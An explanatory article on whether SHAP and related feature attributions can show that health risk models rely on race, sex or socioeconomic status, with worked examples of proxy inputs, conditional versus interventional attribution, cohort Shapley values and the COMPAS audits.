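# Can feature attributions show that a health risk model relies on race, sex or socioeconomic status?

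## What it means for a health model to depend on race or socioeconomic status

A health risk model is a computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate their risk of a disease, a hospital stay or high medical costs over a year. Hospitals and insurers use the estimates to decide who gets a test, a referral or extra care. The models learn from past records, and past care differed by race, sex and income, so they can reproduce those differences even when nobody enters a patient's race or income. To check for this, developers and auditors often use feature attributions, which divide a prediction into a numerical contribution from each input. Whether attributions are useful for this check depends on what it means for a model to "rely on race". The phrase has at least four meanings, and in practice a model can rely on race in one sense but not in another.

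### From patient data to a decision

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model from a class of tools that, by industry estimates, is applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The model uses age, sex, insurance type, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs from a year of insurance claims, but not race. It produces a risk score for the following year, which the health system in the study uses to help choose patients for a care-management programme. The programme gives patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The health system automatically flags patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sends their primary care doctor background data and a prompt to consider the programme. A small change in the score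 therefore matters mainly for patients near one of these thresholds.

Race and sex are protected attributes, which means that law or policy restricts unequal treatment based on them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* forbids the organisations it covers from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. Socioeconomic status, a person's position by income, education, occupation or housing, is not on the list. The rule also requires reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a listed attribute, a requirement HHS repeats in a letter on AI in patient care. Organisations that check inputs this way will find a race column but may well miss a postcode that carries the same information.

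A postcode like that is a proxy input, meaning an input or combination of inputs that carries information about a protected attribute or socioeconomic status. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) give the example of cities with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, where postcode can stand in for ethnicity. They also explain that EU courts can treat a proxy as the attribute itself when the two are inseparable, as with pregnancy and sex, which makes a decision based on the proxy almost impossible to justify. In the United States, by contrast, HHS (2026) announced a rule in July that ends liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more, in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

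The outcome a model predicts can also be a proxy. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict instead of the one that matters, usually because the data don't include the one that matters. The care-management model predicts cost instead of illness, and Black patients have lower costs than equally ill White patients.

Socioeconomic status is harder to audit than race or sex because few health records contain it. Sunjaya, Godinho and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care EHR data on Social Determinants of Health*, compared nine countries and found that Australian records don't include income, so analysts there infer status from the postcode, as they do in Canada and England. Singapore's records include housing type, a rough guide to income, while Peru, the Philippines and Taiwan record income in some form. For the United States, Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues (2018),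 in *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes*, noted that health records do not reliably collect sociodemographic information, so researchers there use proxies. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Guideline-Concordant Care and Clinical Outcomes after Surgical Resection* uses insurance, dividing colon cancer patients into those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and everyone else. The HOUSES index, described in *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system*, uses housing. It matches the address in the health record to four facts in county property data: assessed value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms.

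These stand-ins for socioeconomic status do not agree closely with each other. Morris, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Use of Zip Codes as a Proxy for Socioeconomic Status*, compared the home values of 165 knee-replacement patients in and around Lubbock, Texas, with the average for each patient's ZIP code. The ZIP code average explained 21% of the variance in home values. They also stress that 41% of patients fell more than one standard deviation from their ZIP code's mean, although about 32% would do so under a normal distribution. In a Minnesota cohort of 3,041 people, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, found that of 652 people with low status on the housing-based HOUSES index, only 78, or 12%, also had low status on a national index of neighbourhood deprivation. The overlap could not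 have exceeded 20%, because the neighbourhood index put only 129 people in its low group, but 51 of those 129 did not have low status on HOUSES. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether an audit of a given model and set of patients finds that the model treats poor patients differently.

### Four meanings of sensitivity

Let $A$ be the attribute, coded 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Let $P$ be the other inputs that carry information about $A$, $R$ the remaining inputs, and $f(a,p,r)$ the model's prediction. If the model has no input for the attribute, $f$ does not depend on $a$.

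Direct sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when only the attribute's own input changes:

$$f(1,p,r)-f(0,p,r)$$

For example, an older formula for kidney function gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a White patient with the same blood test result. Liu and colleagues write that this delayed referrals for transplants.

Proxy sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when the inputs that carry the attribute change with it, while everything else stays put:

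$$E[f(1,P,r)\mid A=1,R=r]-E[f(0,P,r)\mid A=0,R=r]$$

Here $E$ is an average over patients. Two equally ill people get different scores because people of their respective races tend to live in different postcodes.

The prediction gap drops the requirement that the patients be alike in other ways, and compares the two groups' average predictions:

$$E[f\mid A=1]-E[f\mid A=0]$$

A stroke model might give Black patients an average risk of 8% and White patients 5%, and real differences in blood pressure could be part of the reason.

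The error gap brings in what actually happened. Let $Y=1$ mean that the patient needed care and $\hat Y=1$ that the score passed the cut-off. One version compares how often the model misses people in need:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=1)-\Pr(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A=0)$$

A heart-attack model that misses 30% of women's heart attacks and 20% of men's has an error gap of 10 percentage points. Other error gaps compare false alarm rates, or measure whether the scores are too high for one group and too low for the other. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) uses the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the differences between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

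Proxy sensitivity is the hardest of these quantities to define because somebody has to decide which inputs go into $P$. The number of diagnoses, for example, reflects both illness and access to doctors. Somebody also has to decide how far a change in one input should spread to others. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring model that puts heavy weight on years of programming experience and almost none on degree subject. Changing only the subject barely moves the prediction, but computing students start programming earlier, so the prediction moves a lot if experience changes too. A health model has the same structure wherever insurance affects how often people see a doctor, and doctor's visits affect which diagnoses end up in the record. The auditor has to choose between these versions by judging which differences between patients are legitimate.

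An invented example shows how much the four quantities can differ. The model uses two inputs, adding 10 points for each chronic condition and 20 points for private insurance. Patients who score 50 or more are offered extra care, and only patients with four conditions need it.

| Patient | Race | Chronic conditions | Private insurance | Score | Needs extra care | Gets an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
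| 1 | White | 2 | yes | 40 | no | no |
| 2 | White | 2 | yes | 40 | no | no |
| 3 | White | 4 | yes | 60 | yes | yes |
| 4 | White | 4 | yes | 60 | yes | yes |
| 5 | Black | 2 | yes | 40 | no | no |
| 6 | Black | 2 | no | 20 | no | no |
| 7 | Black | 4 | yes | 60 | yes | yes |
| 8 | Black | 4 | no | 40 | yes | no |

Direct sensitivity to race is zero for every patient, because race is not an input. Proxy sensitivity is 10 points, because White patients have a higher average prediction than Black patients with the same number of conditions (60 against 50 for four conditions, and 40 against 30 for two). The prediction gap is also 10 points, with an overall average of 50 for White patients and 40 for Black patients. The model misses one of the two Black patients who need care and neither of the two White patients who do, so the error gap is 50 percentage points.

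Proxy sensitivity and the prediction gap match here only because both groups are equally ill. If every Black patient had one more condition, both groups would average 50 and the prediction gap would disappear. The model would still score a patient without private insurance 20 points lower than an equally ill patient who has it, and the patients without it would still all be Black. Conversely, a model that counted only conditions would not use insurance, but it would show a prediction gap whenever one group was sicker.

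### Why removing race does not remove its influence

The model could have learned to add 20 points for private insurance without anyone choosing that number. Suppose the developers trained it to predict next year's spending, expressed in points, and that among these eight patients spending came to 10 points per condition plus 30 points for White patients. With race as an input, the model would learn exactly that rule, and the prediction gap would be 30 points. Without race, the model's best guess for patients with private insurance would include the average of the race-related points across that group. Four of them are White and two are Black, so the average is 20 points. Everyone without private insurance is Black, so the model would add nothing for them. This is the scoring rule in the table.

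The general version is short. If the label averages $g(x)+b\,a$ for patients with inputs $x$ and attribute $a$, then the most accurate prediction without the attribute is

$$E[Y\mid x]=g(x)+b\,\Pr(A=1\mid x)$$

When an attribute is deleted, the model in effect replaces it with its probability given the other inputs. If those inputs predict the attribute almost perfectly, the probability is close to 0 or 1 for everyone, and deletion changes almost nothing. If they carry no information about it, the probability is the same for everyone. Most health data lie somewhere between, which is why deletion cut the gap in the example from 30 points to 10 but did not eliminate it.

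Researchers call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness". *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) applies the term to any model that does not take the protected attribute as an input, whatever its other inputs are. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) judges this approach generally insufficient because other inputs can act as proxies for the attribute, and it gives geographic location as an example.

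The effect of a proxy also depends on $b$ in the formula. If the label does not differ by group once the other inputs are known, $b$ is zero and even a perfect proxy does no harm. Weerts and colleagues describe this as the difference between proxy capacity, which is how well an input can reconstruct the attribute, and proxy use, which is how much that input drives the predictions.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that separates them. They measured capacity by training a second model to predict the attribute from the other inputs and computing its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For sex in a large set of chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.998, yet a disease model trained on the same images had true positive rates for men and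 women only about 1 percentage point apart. They then changed the training labels of some of the women's X-rays from diseased to healthy and tested on untouched data. The gap rose to 9 points when a fifth of the women's positive labels were flipped, and to 48 when all of them were. In a set of employment records where the other inputs predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68, flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group moved the gap from 5 points to 9. Errors in real labels are not random flips, so the sizes of these gaps are not a forecast for any hospital, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction that a strong proxy causes harm when the label is also biased.

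A model's error rates can differ between groups even when none of its inputs acts as a proxy for group membership. Liu and colleagues trained dementia models on diagnoses, age, sex and markers for years without a visit, with no socioeconomic input. In their larger cohort, of 19,572 people, the random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had a balanced error rate of 27.7% for patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods and 25.8% for the rest. This measure is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but all four types of model had a higher balanced error rate for the most deprived group. Incomplete records are one plausible cause, because a model will do worse for patients whose illnesses were not recorded. Juhn and colleagues found that asthma models made errors 1.35 times as often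 for children in the lowest socioeconomic quartile as for better-off children, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others.

### Feature attribution

The most common attributions in this field are SHAP values, which apply a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team and the prediction is the winnings. For a model with $n$ inputs, let $N$ be the full set of inputs and $v(S)$ the average prediction when the inputs in the set $S$ keep this patient's values and the missing ones take values from other patients. The SHAP value of input $i$ is

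$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the average prediction when input $i$ is added to the inputs already in $S$. The fraction weights each set $S$ so that the sum is an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders, so the SHAP values are easy to calculate by hand. Patient 8 has four conditions, no private insurance and a score of 40. Before any input is known, the prediction is 45, the average over all eight patients. If the conditions are added first, they give 40 points, and insurance adds the all-patient average of 15, since three quarters of patients have private insurance. The prediction rises to 55, a change of +10. Adding the patient's insurance status then lowers it to 40, a change of −15. If insurance is added first,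 the average patient's three conditions give a prediction of 30, a change of −15, and adding patient 8's conditions then raises it to 40, a change of +10. The changes are the same in both orders, so the SHAP values are +10 for conditions and −15 for insurance.

The two orders give the same result because this model only adds up the points for each feature. They would differ if private insurance added its 20 points only for patients with four conditions. For patient 3, who has private insurance and four conditions, the average prediction would then be 37.5 and the patient's own score 60. Insurance would add 2.5 points if it came first and 5 if it came second, so its SHAP value would be the average, 3.75. The SHAP value for the conditions would be 18.75.

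In each case the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction: 10 − 15 is 40 − 45, and 3.75 + 18.75 is 60 − 37.5. This holds for any model,

$$\sum_i \phi_i=f(x)-E[f(X)]$$

because in every order the steps lead from the average prediction to the patient's own, and an average over orders does the same. The guarantee covers the total only. How the total splits among correlated inputs depends on how one fills in the missing ones: interventional attributions fill them in independently of the known inputs, conditional attributions with values typical of people who share the known ones. The two agree in the table because illness and insurance are unrelated there.

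To describe a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over many patients, as Anderson and Visweswaran do to rank inputs by importance. In the table, these averages are 10 for conditions and 7.5 for insurance, and race has no entry. Exact computation quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. One of Anderson and Visweswaran's datasets, on bleeding risk in patients taking anticoagulants, has 210 inputs and therefore more than $10^{63}$ subsets, so in practice analysts use approximations.

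Other attribution methods do not average over orders. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the health model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and they describe how the health model behaves on data close to this patient's.

Gradient heatmaps, which are common for medical images, colour each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the model's output. A bright region is one where small changes would alter the prediction, which is not quite the same as a region that produced it.

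Occlusion is a cruder method that covers a patch of the image, or deletes a word from a clinical note, and records how much the prediction changes. The result depends partly on what replaces the missing part, since a replacement such as a grey square on an X-ray doesn't appear in the model's training data.

All of these methods work from the model and its inputs. If the races of patients 4 and 8 in the table were swapped, Black and White patients would both average 45 points and the prediction gap would disappear. Patient 8's insurance would still get −15, because the attribution is calculated without using race. A large attribution for a suspected proxy is therefore not enough to show that predictions differ by race, so the methods need a stricter standard. By the standard used here, an attribution reproduces a sensitivity if it is large when the sensitivity is large and near zero when the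 sensitivity is absent.

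## Attributes that are not among the model's inputs

An auditor can add race to a SHAP analysis even if the model has no race input, but its SHAP value will be zero for every patient, however much the scores differ by race. That value is an average of the changes $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ from adding race, $i$, to sets $S$ of other features. The usual software estimates each $v(S)$ by running the model on altered copies of the patient's data. The model gives the same score to copies that differ only in race, so every change is zero and so is the average.

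Other methods that work by changing inputs have the same limitation. If a model ignores an input, the gradient for that input is zero, deleting it doesn't change the prediction, and LIME gives it a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, point out that any model that leaves out the protected attribute automatically passes such a check.

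The zero correctly measures direct sensitivity but gives no information about proxy sensitivity. In the table of eight patients, all of these methods would give race a zero, although Black patients score 10 points lower on average than equally ill White patients.

### Two ways to fill in a missing input

Whether an unused variable can get anything other than zero depends on what $v(S)$ does with the inputs outside $S$. Write $x_S$ for the patient's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones. Interventional attribution uses

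$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

and draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the known values are. Conditional attribution uses

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

which is the average score of people who share the known values. If all we know is that a patient is 85, interventional attribution fills in the number of past diagnoses from patients of every age, and conditional attribution fills it in from other 85-year-olds. The two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note in their survey of these methods.

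The difference appears even in a model with one input. Let the score equal a patient's past cost, $x_1$, and let $x_2$ be the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood, which the model does not use. Both variables are normally distributed and standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is −0.6, so people in deprived areas tend to have lower past costs. One patient has $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=1.5$. This patient's score is −1 and the average score is 0, so the two attributions must add up to −1.

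| What is known | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cost | −1 | −1 |
| Deprivation | 0 | −0.9 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Only the row for deprivation differs. Interventional attribution draws the missing cost from everybody, and the average cost is 0. Conditional attribution draws it from people who are equally deprived, whose average cost is the correlation times their deprivation, or −0.6 × 1.5 = −0.9. (Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the version of this formula for any number of inputs.)

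Averaged over the two possible orders, the interventional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(-1-0)+(-1-0)\bigr]=-1$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(-1-(-1))\bigr]=0$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(-1-0)+(-1-(-0.9))\bigr]=-0.55$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(-0.9-0)+(-1-(-1))\bigr]=-0.45$$

Conditional attribution therefore assigns almost half of the low score to deprivation, a variable that the model never receives. The average score of equally deprived people is 0.9 below the average for everyone, so deprivation contributes −0.9 when it is added before cost. It contributes nothing when it is added after cost, and the average over the two orders is −0.45.

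The −0.45 also does not depend on this patient's own cost. Someone in an equally deprived area with average cost would score 0, and conditional attribution would split that into −0.45 for deprivation and +0.45 for cost. These numbers reflect what we can learn about the score from each fact, not how the score would change if that fact changed.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real health data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US national health survey, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional attribution gave BMI exactly zero, while conditional attribution gave it a clearly non-zero share and reduced the shares of the model's inputs, because BMI is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to find a model's implicit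 dependence on an attribute that its developers excluded, though they add that simpler tools such as a correlation analysis could also find the inputs that stand in for the excluded attribute.

They argue more broadly that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what the user wants to know. In a model of loan defaults, they replaced applicants' inputs with average values, one at a time, in the order that each method ranked them. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, because none of its steps changed an input that the model ignores. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A patient who wants to know which entries in the record lowered a score has the same kind of question as the loan applicant. An auditor looking for a hidden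 link to race is asking about the data as well as the model, and interventional values answer only the part about the model.

### The same predictions with a different attribution

A developer can also make an attribute's interventional value disappear while hardly changing what the model does. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, begin with a model that takes gender as an input. If the other inputs determine gender exactly, one can write gender as a function of them, $x_1=\tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n)$, and substitute that function into the model:

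$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_n)=f(\tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n),x_2,\dots,x_n)$$

The new model has no gender input, but it gives every real person the same prediction as the old one. Its interventional value for gender is therefore zero, while its conditional value is unchanged because conditional attribution depends only on predictions for realistic data. Chest X-rays come close to meeting the condition, because Ceccon and colleagues predicted sex from them with an AUC of 0.998.

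Frye and colleagues then tried an approximate version on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar for both networks. The 1.5% of predictions that changed could matter to the people concerned, but they are far too few for the retrained network to have stopped treating men and women differently.

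An auditor may not realise that the software is computing interventional values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the definitions behind common SHAP algorithms with what the algorithms calculate. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, has a conditional definition but estimates it by treating the inputs as independent, so its results are effectively interventional. TreeSHAP, which is for models built from decision trees, estimates averages from the training patients that reach each branch. This accounts for some of the correlations among the inputs, but the trees contain no information about variables outside the model, so race still receives no attribution if it is not an input.

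Filling in values independently also creates impossible patients. Mase and colleagues give the example of a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them can be close to arbitrary, yet it still counts towards the attributions of the inputs that the model does use. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits this, using a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial combinations that KernelSHAP generates.

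### Cohort Shapley values

Cohort Shapley values avoid artificial patients by never running the model at all. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, replace each model query with an average over real, similar people. The auditor needs a table of people with their scores and the variables of interest, which can include race whether or not the model uses it. The calculation then goes as follows:

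1. Decide for each variable what counts as similar. For insurance this could be an exact match, and for age a difference of less than five years.
2. Choose a patient and a set of variables $S$, and find everyone who is similar to the patient on all of them. This group is the cohort.
3. Take the cohort's average score as $v(S)$. With no variables chosen, the cohort is everyone.
4. Repeat for every set of variables and put the averages into the ordinary Shapley formula.

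If similarity means an exact match, this is conditional attribution with the averages taken directly from the data. Patient 8 in the table of eight patients, who is Black and has four conditions, no private insurance and a score of 40, has these cohorts:

| Known about patient 8 | Patients in the cohort | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all eight | 45 |
| Race | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40 |
| Conditions | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 55 |
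| Conditions, race | 7, 8 | 50 |
| Insurance | 6, 8 | 30 |
| Insurance, race | 6, 8 | 30 |
| Conditions, insurance | 8 | 40 |
| All three | 8 | 40 |

Adding race lowers the average by 5 points if insurance is still unknown, and does not change it once insurance is known. Race comes before insurance in half of the possible orders, so its cohort Shapley value is −2.5. The same calculation gives +10 for conditions and −12.5 for insurance. Without race in the analysis, insurance's value was −15, so 2.5 points that had been attributed to insurance are now attributed to race.

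Every Black patient in the table gets −2.5 for race and every White patient gets +2.5. That 5-point difference is half of the 10-point prediction gap, and it shows that cohort Shapley values can detect a proxy that interventional attribution misses. But patient 7, who is Black, also gets −2.5 despite having private insurance and a score of 60, the highest in the table. No points were taken from this patient because of race. The value reflects the lower scores of other Black patients, so it would be a mistake to present it to patient 7 as a personal penalty.

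Because the method needs only scores, outsiders can apply it to a commercial product whose code they cannot see. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and that does not use race as an input. Their analysis covers 5,278 Black and White defendants, using scores and records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. The variables are race, age group, gender, number of prior arrests and whether the charge was a felony. Mase and colleagues counted a defendant as predicted to reoffend if the score was in the upper six of COMPAS's ten levels.

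The value for race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one, with averages of +0.067 and −0.101. Adding up the averages for all five variables puts Black defendants about 10 percentage points above the overall rate of high-risk predictions and White defendants about 15 points below it. Race accounts for 17 of the roughly 25 points between the two groups. The race values were larger for men than for women.

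They also applied the method to whether defendants were arrested again within two years. Race had average values of +0.032 for Black and −0.048 for White defendants, about half as large as for the predictions. The scores therefore separated the two groups more than the later arrests did. Some of this could come from cutting a ten-level score in two, since a cut-off can turn a modest difference in risk into a large difference in who counts as high-risk. The arrests are also a proxy label for crimes.

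*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023), which supersedes this analysis, tests the errors directly by subtracting the prediction from the outcome. Race had an average value of −0.036 for Black defendants, who were rearrested less often than predicted, and +0.054 for White defendants, who were rearrested more often. Both averages were clearly different from zero in 1,000 random reweightings of the data. Gender had the largest average, −0.082 for women, so on this measure COMPAS overestimated women's risk by more than it overestimated Black defendants' risk.

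None of this establishes how COMPAS produces its scores. Mase and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Rudin and colleagues, which found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. They decline to draw a conclusion about the tool's fairness, and warn that variables missing from the data could change the size or sign of the effects. That warning applies here because COMPAS uses more inputs than the Broward County data contain. If the data included every input, learning a defendant's race last would not change the estimate of the score, but when inputs are missing, the effects of any that differ between the groups can be attributed to race.

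Mase and colleagues (2020) warn that an auditor who finds a large attribution value for a protected variable must investigate further before concluding that redlining took place. Redlining here means deliberately using a proxy such as neighbourhood to treat people differently by race. The value depends on a correlation between race and the model's scores, which can exist without anyone intending it, or without the model using the correlated input as a substitute for race.

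### What conditional values add and what they require

The cost and deprivation example shows why conditional attribution cannot separate use from mere correlation. Suppose $x_1$ were lung function instead of past cost, with the same correlation of −0.6 with deprivation. Predicting respiratory illness from lung function might be what doctors want, while predicting need from past cost might give people lower scores because they have poor access to care. The attributions would be −0.55 and −0.45 in both cases.

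Researchers disagree about whether a variable the model does not use should get any credit, which Kumar and colleagues call the "indirect influence" debate. Adler and colleagues hold that a model can draw on information about an attribute through the inputs that predict it, so a non-zero value is useful for detecting proxies. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a variable that cannot change the output. For an audit of race or deprivation, Adler and colleagues' position seems right, because the concern is that other inputs carry information about the attribute. Merrick and Taly's position is right for advice to patients, since telling someone that deprivation lowered their score suggests that moving house would raise it, and in the example it would not.

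Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between interventional and conditional attribution as a catch-22. Interventional attribution evaluates the model on unrealistic data, while conditional attribution needs a second model of how all the variables relate. With $d$ variables there are $2^d$ sets to condition on, and there is soon too little data for many of them. The five COMPAS variables have 120 possible combinations, with an average of about 44 defendants in each. Ten more yes-or-no variables would make 122,880 combinations for the same 5,278 people, and many groups would shrink to a single person. A broader definition of similarity makes the groups larger, but the result then depends on the definition. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that conditional values made analysts considerably more confident without making them more accurate.

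Small values are also hard to interpret, because almost any dependence in the data produces one. Mase and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no variables and a model that uses only the first two. When all eight combinations are equally common, the third variable gets a value of zero. When they remove one combination, the third variable's value for the person they examine becomes 2/63, or about 0.03. No two variables in real health records are perfectly independent, so a conditional value of exactly zero for race would be surprising, and an auditor needs some idea of how large a value is worth investigating.

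Attributions also depend on which variables the audit includes. Kumar and colleagues imagine two audits of the same model, one of which includes a non-sensitive variable that perfectly matches the sensitive one. In the cost example, adding a copy of the deprivation index would change the index's value from −0.45 to −0.30 and give the copy −0.30 as well, even though the model and the patient are the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, for audits of a single model, that correlated inputs can also make attributions unstable from one training run to the next.

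Finally, conditional attribution needs the attribute to be in the audit data, even though the model doesn't. This is a serious obstacle for socioeconomic status, which few health records contain. Using a stand-in will usually make the attribution smaller. Morris and colleagues found that ZIP code averages explained 21% of the variance in home values, a correlation of about 0.46. If an auditor's measure of deprivation had that correlation with actual deprivation, and were related to cost only through it, its correlation with cost would be −0.6 × 0.46, or about −0.28. A patient 1.5 standard deviations above average on the stand-in would then get an attribution of about −0.21 instead of −0.45. An auditor could easily conclude from the smaller number that the model depends less on deprivation, when the difference comes only from the poorer measurement.

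### Testing the attribute's own value

If the data include the protected attribute, it can be added to the SHAP analysis even though the model doesn't use it. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes this as a test of demographic parity, which requires that predictions be independent of the attribute. An average absolute SHAP value well above zero would count as a violation.

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proved that the test is exact under two conditions: the model is linear, and its inputs, including the protected one, are independent. For a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ with independent inputs, both kinds of attribution give

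$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-E[X_i])$$

If the protected input varies between people, this is zero for everyone only when $\beta_i=0$. The prediction then depends only on inputs that are independent of the protected one, so the prediction is independent of it too. If $\beta_i$ is not zero, the protected input shifts the prediction and no other input can cancel the shift.

The independence condition rules out proxies. If no other input carries any information about race, race can affect the predictions only through its own coefficient, which can be read directly. The proof is therefore most useful for showing what must hold before anyone can treat a zero as evidence that the model does not rely on race, and health data do not meet the condition.

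Mougan and colleagues also give a counterexample for dependent inputs, in which the protected variable is the square of an input that the model uses. Let $X_1$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, let $X_2=X_1^2$ be the protected variable, and let the model be $f=\beta_0+\beta_1X_1$ with $\beta_1\neq0$. The interventional value of $X_2$ is zero because the model does not use it. The conditional value is

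$$\phi_2=\frac{\beta_1}{2}\,E[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]$$

and this is zero as well. People with $X_2=1$ are equally likely to have $X_1=-1$ or $X_1=1$, and people with $X_2=4$ are equally likely to have −2 or 2, so the conditional average is 0 in both groups.

The predictions still depend on the group. With $\beta_0=0$ and $\beta_1=1$, the scores are −1 and 1 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other. A programme that enrolled everyone above 1.5 would take half of the second group and nobody from the first. The prediction gap is also zero, because it compares averages and the groups differ only in the spread of their scores. A protected attribute will rarely be the exact square of another variable, but two groups can easily have the same average and a different spread, and decisions about extra care usually concern the patients with the highest scores. Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the whole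 distribution of attributions between groups instead.

An attribute can have low importance in a model even when the model's predictions differ widely between groups. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) present a code-editor extension that trains a small neural network on a dataset and checks it for bias. They ran it on 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Race was one of the inputs, and its average SHAP importance was 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, 0.690 for age and 0.688 for marital status. In the same analysis, one racial group was predicted to have a high income only 56% as often as the other (a ratio of 0.564). US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

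Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari conclude that race probably influences the predictions through correlated inputs. That is plausible, and the direct effect looks too small to explain the ratio. A low average can hide a larger effect on a small group. In a linear model, an input that shifts the score by $\beta$ for a share $p$ of people has an average absolute SHAP value of $2p(1-p)|\beta|$. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, an importance of 0.010 would correspond to a shift of about 0.056 in the log-odds, which changes the odds by about 6%. Even that shift is far too small to halve a group's rate of favourable predictions.

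The numbers come from the tool's own network, not from a model that anyone uses to make decisions. The tool compares only two groups, although the census data have five racial categories, and Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that this split does not suit attributes with more than two values. The ratio would look the same whether education was a proxy for race or simply predicted income well and differed between the groups.

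## Comparing attributions between groups of patients

An auditor can calculate attributions for the inputs that the model does use, rather than for race, and compare them between Black and White patients. The auditor needs to know each patient's race only to sort patients into groups, so the comparison works even with interventional attributions, which are zero for race itself.

### Dividing a prediction gap among the inputs

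A patient's SHAP values add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. Averaging both sides over everyone with attribute value $a$ gives

$$\sum_i E[\phi_i\mid A=a]=E[f\mid A=a]-E[f]$$

The overall average $E[f]$ is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for $A=0$ from the one for $A=1$:

$$E[f\mid A=1]-E[f\mid A=0]=\sum_i\bigl(E[\phi_i\mid A=1]-E[\phi_i\mid A=0]\bigr)$$

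The left side is the prediction gap, and the right side divides it among the inputs. The identity holds for any model and for both interventional and conditional attributions, so in this sense attributions reproduce a group difference exactly. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, in the SHAP documentation, applies the idea to demographic parity. In the table of eight patients, insurance accounts for the whole 10-point gap, because its average attribution is +5 for White patients and −5 for Black patients, while the average for chronic conditions is zero in both groups.

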